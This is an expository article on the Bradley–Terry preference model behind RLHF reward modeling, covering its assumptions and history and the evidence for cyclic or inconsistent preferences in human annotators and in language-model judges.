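# The Bradley–Terry assumption in RLHF theory and what happens when preferences violate it

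## The Bradley–Terry model and the assumptions it makes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between responses. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tone or helpfulness, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person (an annotator) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and they fit a reward model to these choices: a function, usually a neural network, that gives each prompt and response one number. Finally they use reinforcement learning to push the language model, now "the policy", towards responses with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close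 to the model it started from, the reference policy. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the policy π should maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy has a simple form. Take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

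Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities for a response as that response's reward. Any reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. DPO therefore still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how rewards determine the probability of each choice.

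### The model and where it came from

That assumption is usually the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The S-shaped σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine the gaps between responses but not whether a response is good in absolute terms. An older, equivalent form gives each response a positive strength s = e^r, and A beats B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

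Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, looking for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.36 if the reward model gave the chosen response a 70% chance of winning, and 1.20 if it gave that response a 30% chance.

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where no instrument measures the quality being judged and judges' palates tire quickly, so it helps to present only a few samples at a time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reported that the model usually fit data from food technology and consumer testing well. When it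 fit poorly, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. It assumes that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person looks at it, and that a person comparing two items reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. In the simplest version, impressions of each item are normally distributed with equal variance, so the win rate is a cumulative normal function of the score gap, whereas Bradley–Terry uses a logistic function. The function that turns a score gap into a win rate is called the link function. For pairs, the two models differ only in their link functions, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes their predictions as virtually identical.

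The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 by considering choices among many options. Luce's choice axiom holds that the relative odds of choosing A or B stay the same whichever other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The axiom implies that each option has a strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total strength of the available options. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings by assuming that a person picks a winner from the full set, then a runner-up from what remains, and so on. With only two options, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

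Statisticians also like the model because it adds the least structure beyond each item's average win rate. Among all tables of pairwise win rates with the same averages, the Bradley–Terry table has the highest entropy. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's role to that of the Gaussian distribution. The entropy property makes the model a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

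### One triple of responses

The formula combines four assumptions that writers often fail to distinguish. It assumes that each response has a single score and that the logistic curve turns score gaps into win rates. It also assumes that nothing else about the occasion affects the choice, such as which response came first or what other responses were in view, and that all annotators share the same scores. A small example shows that the single score and the logistic curve are separate assumptions.

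Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Each result corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or a score gap of about 0.85. Under Bradley–Terry the gaps add, so the odds multiply, and A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, predicts 85.3%, and it would take thousands of judgments of A against C to tell the two predictions apart. The Bradley–Terry formula can also be derived from the multiplication rule alone, by a 1955 argument of the statistician I. J. Good that Hamilton and colleagues retrace.

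Now let the true rate for A against C be something else.

If the win rate between A and C is 78%, the logistic curve is wrong, but each response can still have a single score. Any link function that gives 70% for a score gap of one unit and 78% for a gap of two reproduces all three rates. So can a model in which judgments of some responses vary more than judgments of others. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* makes a similar point with an example in which two win rates of 71% come from unequal score gaps, because people's impressions of the items vary by different amounts. If impressions of A and C vary about three and a half times as much as impressions of B, normal noise around fixed scores gives 70%, 70% and 78%.

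If A beats C only 60% of the time, no increasing link function can fit all three rates. A beats B 70% of the time, and B is ahead of C, so A's lead over C must be larger than its lead over B. Any increasing link function must then give A at least a 70% chance against C. The general condition is strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every model that converts score gaps into win probabilities with a single increasing function satisfies this condition, including the Thurstone model with equal variances. The ranking A, B, C still predicts the likelier winner of every pair, so it is enough for someone who only needs an ordering.

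If A beats C only 40% of the time, scores cannot reproduce even the order of preference. A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This is a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, so any set of scores will put at least one pair in the wrong order.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds for three responses A, B and C, the product of the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A exactly equals the product of the win rates of A over C, C over B and B over A. Preferences that fail this test violate the model.

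| True rate at which A beats C | What fails | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over C, C over B, B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | nothing | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 78% | the logistic curve | 0.108 | 0.070 |
| 60% | also strong stochastic transitivity | 0.196 | 0.054 |
| 40% | also any consistent ranking | 0.294 | 0.036 |

Conversely, if every pair has a known win rate strictly between 0 and 1, and the product of the win rates around every triple is the same in both directions, then Bradley–Terry scores exist. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) extends this condition to data where some pairs were never compared. The products must then match around every loop that the comparisons form, however long. If the comparisons form no loop, scores exist for any win rates strictly between 0 and 1.

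This matters for RLHF because, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out, developers usually have each response compared with only one other, once. Such a dataset contains no three responses that were all compared with one another, so its choices alone cannot refute the Bradley–Terry model. For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from the dataset does not show that the preferences pass the product test. To run that test, developers would also have to ask people to compare A with C.

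Checking the model also requires enough judgments of each pair. The percentages above are true probabilities, and with 50 judgments a true 84.5% could easily show up as 78%. Bradley gives a standard test that compares the model's fit with the fit of a separate free rate for every pair. Applied to 372 judgments from a taste test of four versions of a product, it gave no reason to doubt the model. The model can fail in more ways as the number of items grows, because n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise rates and Bradley–Terry has only n − 1 free scores to match them. Ten items, for example, have 45 rates and 9 free scores.

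In the 78% case, how much the wrong link function matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which is true if the developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under the KL-penalized objective, however, the gaps between scores determine how much probability the policy gives each response. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores lead to a policy that produces them in the ratio 49:21:9. A different link function would give different gaps from the same comparisons, and therefore a different policy.

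### The setting and the other options

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for which response the annotator reads first. Bradley describes an extension that multiplies the strength of the first item by a constant. If the constant is 1.5 and the true odds of A beating B are 7 to 3, A wins 77.8% of the time when it comes first and 60.9% when it comes second. Showing each order equally often gives an average of 69.3%, slightly below the true 70%, and Bradley remarks that balancing the order is not exactly the right correction.

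Plackett–Luce also assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. In the example, A, B and C have strengths of 49, 21 and 9, so the model predicts that people who see all three together choose A 62% of the time, B 27% and C 11%. The odds of A against B remain 7 to 3. This assumption seems reasonable unless one option is nearly a copy of another. If the same people choose among A, B and a light rewording of A, the model predicts that B's share drops from 30% against A alone to 18%. But anyone who preferred B to A presumably prefers it to the rewording too, so we would expect B to keep roughly its 30% while the two versions of A split the rest. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after a traveller who chooses between a car and two buses that differ only in colour.

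Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that Luce's axiom is vacuous when every choice is between two options, because there is no larger set to check it against. Yellott found a similar limit in Thurstone's model of independent noisy impressions. More than one noise distribution gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs, but only the double exponential, or Gumbel, distribution also agrees with Luce when people choose among three options. So a developer who collects only pairs need not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, unless other responses on the screen affect the judgment, but one who asks annotators to rank four responses and fits Plackett–Luce does assume it.

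### Whose scores they are

When comparisons come from many people, the probability in the formula needs an interpretation. Sun and colleagues give one in which each response has a fixed true value and each annotator sees that value plus a personal bias. The difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. This interpretation allows annotators to disagree, but only as random scatter around the same true values.

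In 1927, Thurstone thought it was safe to pool judges provided the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of what they judged. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains a small example of such a split. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair. The first taster preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. The diets barely differ in the pooled data, and in Bradley's later analysis most of the effect comes from the tasters' disagreement.

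Pooling preferences can not only hide differences between annotators but also create a cycle when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 30% rank them C, A, B. Together they prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, but A to C only 40% of the time, which is the cycle in the last row of the table. A cycle in pooled data therefore doesn't prove that any one annotator has cyclic preferences, and checking that each annotator is consistent doesn't show that one reward can represent them all.

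### The reward class and the promise of a guarantee

The first four assumptions concern people, and the fifth, realizability, concerns the learner. This is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the reward class, which is the set of reward functions the learner can return, for instance every function that a particular neural network can compute as its weights vary. Realizability can fail even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of a response, and A and B are equally long. Whatever its weights, the model will predict that A is preferred to B 50% of the time, while the true rate is 70%. Bradley–Terry can also be wrong however large the reward class is. A network large enough to compute any function still returns one number per response, so it cannot reproduce the cycle. Statisticians call both cases misspecification, because no member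 of the assumed family produces the true choice probabilities. Giving the reward model the text of the response can fix the first case, but no choice of reward class can fix the second.

Theorists need these assumptions to prove learning guarantees. Such a guarantee gives a number of comparisons sufficient to keep the error and the chance of failure within limits the developer chooses. In some guarantees, the error is in the predicted win rates. Sun and colleagues prove one for neural networks that score an embedding (a numerical summary) of the prompt and response. The error shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The bound shrinks extremely slowly for embeddings with a thousand dimensions or more, so it guarantees little for a dataset of realistic size.

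Other guarantees are that the policy's average true reward will be within the tolerated error of the best policy's. These also require coverage, which Raheja and Pochhi define as a limit on how much more likely a response can be under a policy than under the process that collected the data. Roughly, the comparisons must include the kinds of responses that a good policy would give.

Both kinds of theorem use the true reward as the standard for judging results. If A beats C 40% of the time, no such reward exists, so neither kind applies. A developer can still fit a reward model to those comparisons and train a policy on it, and people may well like the result.

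## Cycles and inconsistency in human comparison data

No reward model can reproduce cyclic preferences, so it matters how often people have them. When people compare A with B, B with C and A with C, some of their answers will form a cycle even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so counting those cycles doesn't directly measure how often their preferences are cyclic.

### Cycles that appear by chance

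Comparison data can contain cycles even when a single set of scores generates every judgment, as Bradley–Terry assumes. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires that A beat C 84.5% of the time. With one judgment of each pair, the probability of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6%. The probability of the reverse cycle is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, which is also 7.6%, so about 15% of these triples are cyclic. If the three scores are equal, Bradley–Terry makes every choice a coin flip, and 25% of triples are cyclic.

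The number of cycles is poor evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, a pattern that no increasing link function can produce. Single judgments then form a cycle 25% of the time, exactly as often as coin flips do. The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley–Terry both directions are equally common, which is what the product test checks, but in this example one direction is 3.6 times as common as the other. Detecting this imbalance requires many independent judgments of the same three responses. One judgment per pair on thousands of different triples can't reveal it, because the label A is assigned arbitrarily in each triple.

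Counting cycles was originally a test of the judge rather than of the model. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recounts that Kendall and Smith introduced the number of cyclic triples, and a coefficient of consistency based on it, to check how reliable a judge is. Even for that purpose, a high count is ambiguous, because the judge may be careless or may be comparing things of nearly equal quality.

### Tversky's gambles

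In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences. He used five gambles in which a larger prize always came with a smaller chance of winning. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and take the larger prize. The difference was harder to ignore between the two gambles at the ends of the range, and the same person might switch to the safer one. Of 18 volunteers, Tversky kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles and offered them each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to make earlier answers hard to remember. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and by that measure some people's preferences were cyclic.

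In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined these data along with more than 20 other studies and found no unambiguous evidence that any individual has intransitive preferences. They object partly to the majority rule, and give the example of a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to that day's classroom. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order of the places by distance changes from day to day. Over the term, the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, even though the professor's ranking is consistent on any given day. The three days correspond to the three groups of annotators whose pooled preferences formed a cycle.

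Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different requirement, that a person always has some ranking in mind, which may change from one choice to the next. With five options or fewer, choice rates meet this requirement exactly when every three options satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice rates that broke this inequality for at least one triple, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant. Counts of violations are also unreliable because a participant who broke six inequalities, all by tiny amounts, provided weaker evidence against the requirement than one who broke a single inequality.

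The other data look similar. In 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices, four departures were significant, about as many as a test with a 5% error rate would flag by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student.

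These results are good evidence that strong cycles are rare in choices between gambles, but weaker evidence that people have no cyclic tendencies at all. In simulations, the test caught 77% of randomly chosen patterns that break the requirement, but many of those patterns are far from anything a consistent person would produce. With 20 repetitions, the test would be less likely to detect a mild tendency to cycle. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) cite reports of intransitive choice from as recently as 2021 and call it a recurring phenomenon, but note that researchers still disagree about how common it is.

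Someone can pass this test and still violate Bradley–Terry, which matters more for RLHF. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 40% of the time. The left side of the inequality is then 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1, so a person with these choice rates passes. A changing mixture of consistent rankings can produce these rates, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores can. Passing the test is therefore little evidence for Bradley–Terry, although failing it would refute the model, because Bradley–Terry rates always satisfy the inequality.

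A search for majority cycles can also miss smaller departures from Bradley–Terry. Singh and Davidov split a table of preferences into a part that scores can produce and a purely cyclic part. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Their method, applied to the log-odds, gives a score gap of 0.42 between neighbouring responses and a cyclic part of 0.43. There is no majority cycle, even though the cyclic part is as large as the score gap.

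### Designers comparing images

Experiments with gambles provide little evidence about how people judge AI output. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the few datasets in which the same people compared every pair among several AI outputs. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, judged pictures that four image generators had made from the same prompt. They judged the pictures on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Every designer in a group compared all six pairs of pictures for each prompt.

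No individual designer's released judgments contain a cycle. But designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, so the released data can't show how often a designer would have contradicted an earlier choice.

Zhu and colleagues look instead for cycles in the majority vote of the five designers. If all five ranked the four pictures at random, 21.1% of prompts would have at least one majority cycle. That chance rate is specific to this design, and would be 62.5% if a coin flip decided each of the six pairs. For comparison, the researchers drew groups of five people and four items from older datasets on sushi, films and photo-style AI images.

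| Judgments | Sets of four items with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Designers, lowest of nine criteria (whether the picture contains the right text) | 6.2% |
| Designers, highest of nine criteria (three tied) | 15.0% |
| Photo-style AI images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Five random rankings | 21.1% |

All nine criteria have cycle rates below chance, four of them significantly. The criteria at 15% each have 12 prompts with a cycle, compared with about 17 expected from random rankings. That difference is small enough that it could be due to luck.

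Rates like these are also compatible with Bradley–Terry, because small panels judging close contests will produce some cycles even when the model holds. Suppose that 60% of designers prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If five independent judgments decide each pair by majority, the three results form a cycle 16% of the time. With 70% in place of 60%, the figure drops to 5%.

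Zhu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the low rates rule out factions with incompatible tastes. In their account, such factions would push the cycle rate above chance, while a weak shared ranking with personal noise would push it below. They infer that one pooled model, such as Bradley–Terry, should suit the data better than a mixture of models. But a low cycle rate rules out only some kinds of faction. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share the opposite ranking, the three win every vote and the majority preference never cycles. A majority cycle needs at least three different rankings. The agreement between individual designers is better evidence against two camps. In each group, one designer was in the most discordant pair on nearly every criterion, which looks more like one unusual judge than a divided group.

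The designers did disagree a lot. They split three to two on 46.6% of pairs and were unanimous on only 17.3%. On average a designer sided with the majority 74.1% of the time, but this counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people flipping coins would score 68.8% on the same measure. (Zhu and colleagues list 62.5% as the chance level, which is actually the probability of a three-to-two split.)

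### Judgments of language-model responses

Few published datasets have the same people judge every pair among three or more language-model responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It reports results from people who took a consistency test designed for AI judges. Each question had six answers, which makes 15 pairs, and people gave two verdicts on each pair, one for each order of presentation. On the harder version, where all six answers came from the same model, the two verdicts differed for 33.2% of pairs. Turning the 30 verdicts on a question into a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, would require changing 6.5 of them on average.

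These numbers don't measure how often any one person's preferences form a cycle. Different people judged each pair in its two orders, so a mismatch may be a disagreement between people rather than an effect of order or a change of mind. Each mismatched pair also requires at least one change under any ranking. Mismatches on a third of the 15 pairs therefore account for about 5 of the 6.5 changes, leaving only about 1.5 for contradictions between different pairs.

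Much larger datasets can be less useful for finding cycles. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but they checked only AI judges for cycles. Most of the human comparisons come from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, and the dataset treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if its score from users is higher. These comparisons cannot form a cycle because numerical scores always put comments in a consistent order. Cycles are also impossible when an annotator rates each response, or ranks several at once, and a developer converts the result into pairs.

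Researchers who want data with cyclic preferences may have to construct it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a test set made from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The cycles come from changing the criterion between pairs, so A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. These cycles show that an alternative model may be useful if people behave this way, but they don't show that people do.

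Annotators might switch criteria without meaning to. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of someone who judges two pairs of sentences by their grammar and the third by fluency. An instruction to pick the better response makes this easy to do, because it doesn't specify a criterion. We can't tell from ordinary RLHF data how often this happens, because each response usually appears in only one comparison, which is labeled only once.

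### Repeating the same choice

Repeating questions is easier than collecting complete sets of pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

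Inconsistency of this kind is compatible with Bradley–Terry, which treats choices as probabilistic. A score gap of about 1.4 corresponds to an 80% chance of picking the higher-scoring response. Someone who chooses with that probability, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The difference between strong and slight preferences also fits the model, since a larger gap should make choices more stable. A 68% agreement rate estimated from only 75 comparisons could easily be off by ten points.

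Different people agree with one another almost as often as they agree with themselves. Feng and colleagues cite rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two projects that compare language-model responses. Perhaps most disagreement therefore comes from the ordinary variability of individual judgment rather than from differences in taste. This is only a guess, because these two rates and the self-agreement rate come from different tasks. To check it, researchers would have to ask several people to judge the same pairs twice.

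### Annotators with no preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people will answer questions about issues on which they have no opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

The clearest examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. An accurate answer about whether geocaches can be buried received scores of 89 and 15 from the same person. No obvious preference explains either case.

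Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is less clear about how common this is. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of those 136, the responses were different, so people may have had good reason to score them differently. Only 44 cases involved the same prompt, response and model. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, based on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

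For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators from this dataset flips the majority's verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts.

"Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here, since nobody rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. A person who rates a mild privacy request at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 raises their inconsistency score, though they may just be telling the two apart.

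The 18.6% also seems to be a mistake. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators therefore changes the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, is close to the published figure. The comparison also lacks a control. Using a random half of the annotators would probably change the verdict on some borderline prompts too, and the researchers don't report how many.

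Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is directional. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, which symmetric errors around a shared opinion would not produce. This is their reply to the objection that the flips are just noise, which a richer model with separate parameters for each annotator could absorb, rather than evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

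A difference in average ratings doesn't violate Bradley–Terry. If one person rates every prompt 13 points lower than another, the two still agree about which of any two prompts is more harmful. A uniform shift leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. The verdicts flip because the simulation uses a fixed cutoff of 50, whereas a comparison has no cutoff.

Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms goes beyond strictness. Li and colleagues found that people's backgrounds and values affect how much weight they give to particular harms, such as harm to children. These differences can change which of two prompts a person considers worse, in which case no single set of scores describes everyone. The effects were small, and they come from ratings of prompts, so they don't show how often annotators would disagree about pairs of responses.

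Non-attitudes could still violate Bradley–Terry in another way, when they are mixed with real preferences. The model can describe someone who has no preferences and flips a coin every time, by assigning equal scores. But suppose only 20% of judgments are coin flips and the other 80% follow Bradley–Terry, with A beating B and B beating C 90% of the time and A beating C 98.8% of the time. The combined win rates are 82%, 82% and 89%. From two win rates of 82%, Bradley–Terry would predict that A beats C 95% of the time. The coin flips keep every win rate below 90%, however large the score gap, while the model's logistic curve approaches 100% as the gap grows.

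The noise here is a fairly mild form of misspecification, because the responses stay in the right order and a link function that levels off at 90% would fit all three rates. The size of the error depends on how strongly the other annotators agree. If their win rates are 70%, 70% and 84.5%, the same share of coin flips makes Bradley–Terry's prediction for A against C wrong by only 1.4 percentage points.

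## Cycles in the judgments of AI models

Researchers rarely have enough repeated human judgments of the same three responses to run the product test. With an AI judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person, they can ask the same question hundreds of times, and the judge has no memory of its earlier answers. Often they don't need to repeat the question, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) before it answers. If the answer is just "1" or "2", they can read the choice probability directly. These probabilities also contain information that a single verdict leaves out. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging over them predicted human preferences better than taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

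Bradley–Terry allows some cycles in single verdicts, but a cycle in the preference probabilities refutes the model. This matters for RLHF because developers also fit reward models to comparisons that AI judges have labelled.

### An early measurement

The AlpacaEval benchmark ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one fixed baseline model. This only works well if the judge's preferences are transitive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are, using responses from 20 models and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long superseded. Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities across the two orders. For four trios of models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three responses were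 not transitive.

| Difference in quality between the models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models it compared were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles was not far from the 25% that coin flips would give, whichever models it compared. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the responses. Averaging two contradictory answers gives a probability near 50%, so a tiny difference can decide which response counts as preferred. Order effects don't explain every cycle, because GPT-4-Turbo also had some on instructions where the order changed none of its preferences.

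Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing the prompt. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order but more prone to cycles.

A count of cycles gives no indication of their size. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model that puts every pair at 50% is wrong by only two points. If each rate is 95%, the same model is wrong by 45 points. Xu and colleagues therefore also used a measure they call soft non-transitivity deviation. They predict the win rate for each pair from the other two pairs, using the Bradley–Terry rule that score gaps add:

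log-odds(A over B) = log-odds(A over C) − log-odds(B over C)

They then compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities and average it over the three pairs. The result is zero exactly when the three responses pass the product test. It measures any misfit to Bradley–Terry, not just cycles, so it is also positive when only the logistic curve is wrong. The averages were 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

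When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. Two models with equal scores should do equally well against a third, whatever the link function. The difference could come from the averaging rather than from inconsistent judgments. Even if the preferences on every instruction fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, their average generally won't, because the score gaps differ from one instruction to the next.

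These inconsistencies made the leaderboard depend on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. They got better results by comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the outcomes. With an adjustment for response length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. The number of pairs in the same order as in the human ranking rose from 173 to 177 out of 190. Some of this gain may come from using 19 opponents for each model instead of one. Still, a Bradley–Terry fit can evidently give a good ranking from data that violate the model.

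### Why published rates differ so much

Other researchers have reported anything from no cycles at all to inconsistency in two-thirds of responses, largely because they count different things.

Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority of three calls as the verdict on each pair. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they seem to leave out triples in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. If so, coin flips would give a rate of 50% rather than 25%, and the reported rates correspond to roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

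In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o compared ten responses to each problem. Its preferences contained at least one cycle on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. These percentages can be high even when few triples are cyclic, because ten responses form 120 triples. If 1% of triples were cyclic, roughly independently of one another, about 70% of problems would have at least one cycle.

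The highest figure is 68%, which *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of responses that belong to a group with inconsistent preferences, and ties can create such a group. If a judge rates A and B equal, rates B and C equal, and prefers A to C, all three responses count as non-transitive, although a judge that overlooks small differences would answer this way.

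Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, separated ties from outright cycles. They had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, and treated a pair as tied if the model's verdict changed with the order of the two texts. No model had a measurable rate of outright cycles (0.0% of triples for each). Triples with two ties and one clear preference were much more common, at 3.6% to 29.3%.

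### One ranking or several

Repeating each question lets researchers test for strong stochastic transitivity as well as cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests for both in seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

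The researchers ranked the items by Borda score, which is an item's average win rate against the others. For every three items A, B and C in that order, they measured how far A's win rate against C fell short of the larger of two other rates, A's against B and B's against C. They then averaged the shortfall over all triples.

Some shortfall will appear by chance even if every item has a single score. To estimate how much, they fitted an increasing curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the difference in Borda scores, without assuming that the curve is logistic. They then used this curve to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with the same number of judgments as the real data. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations.

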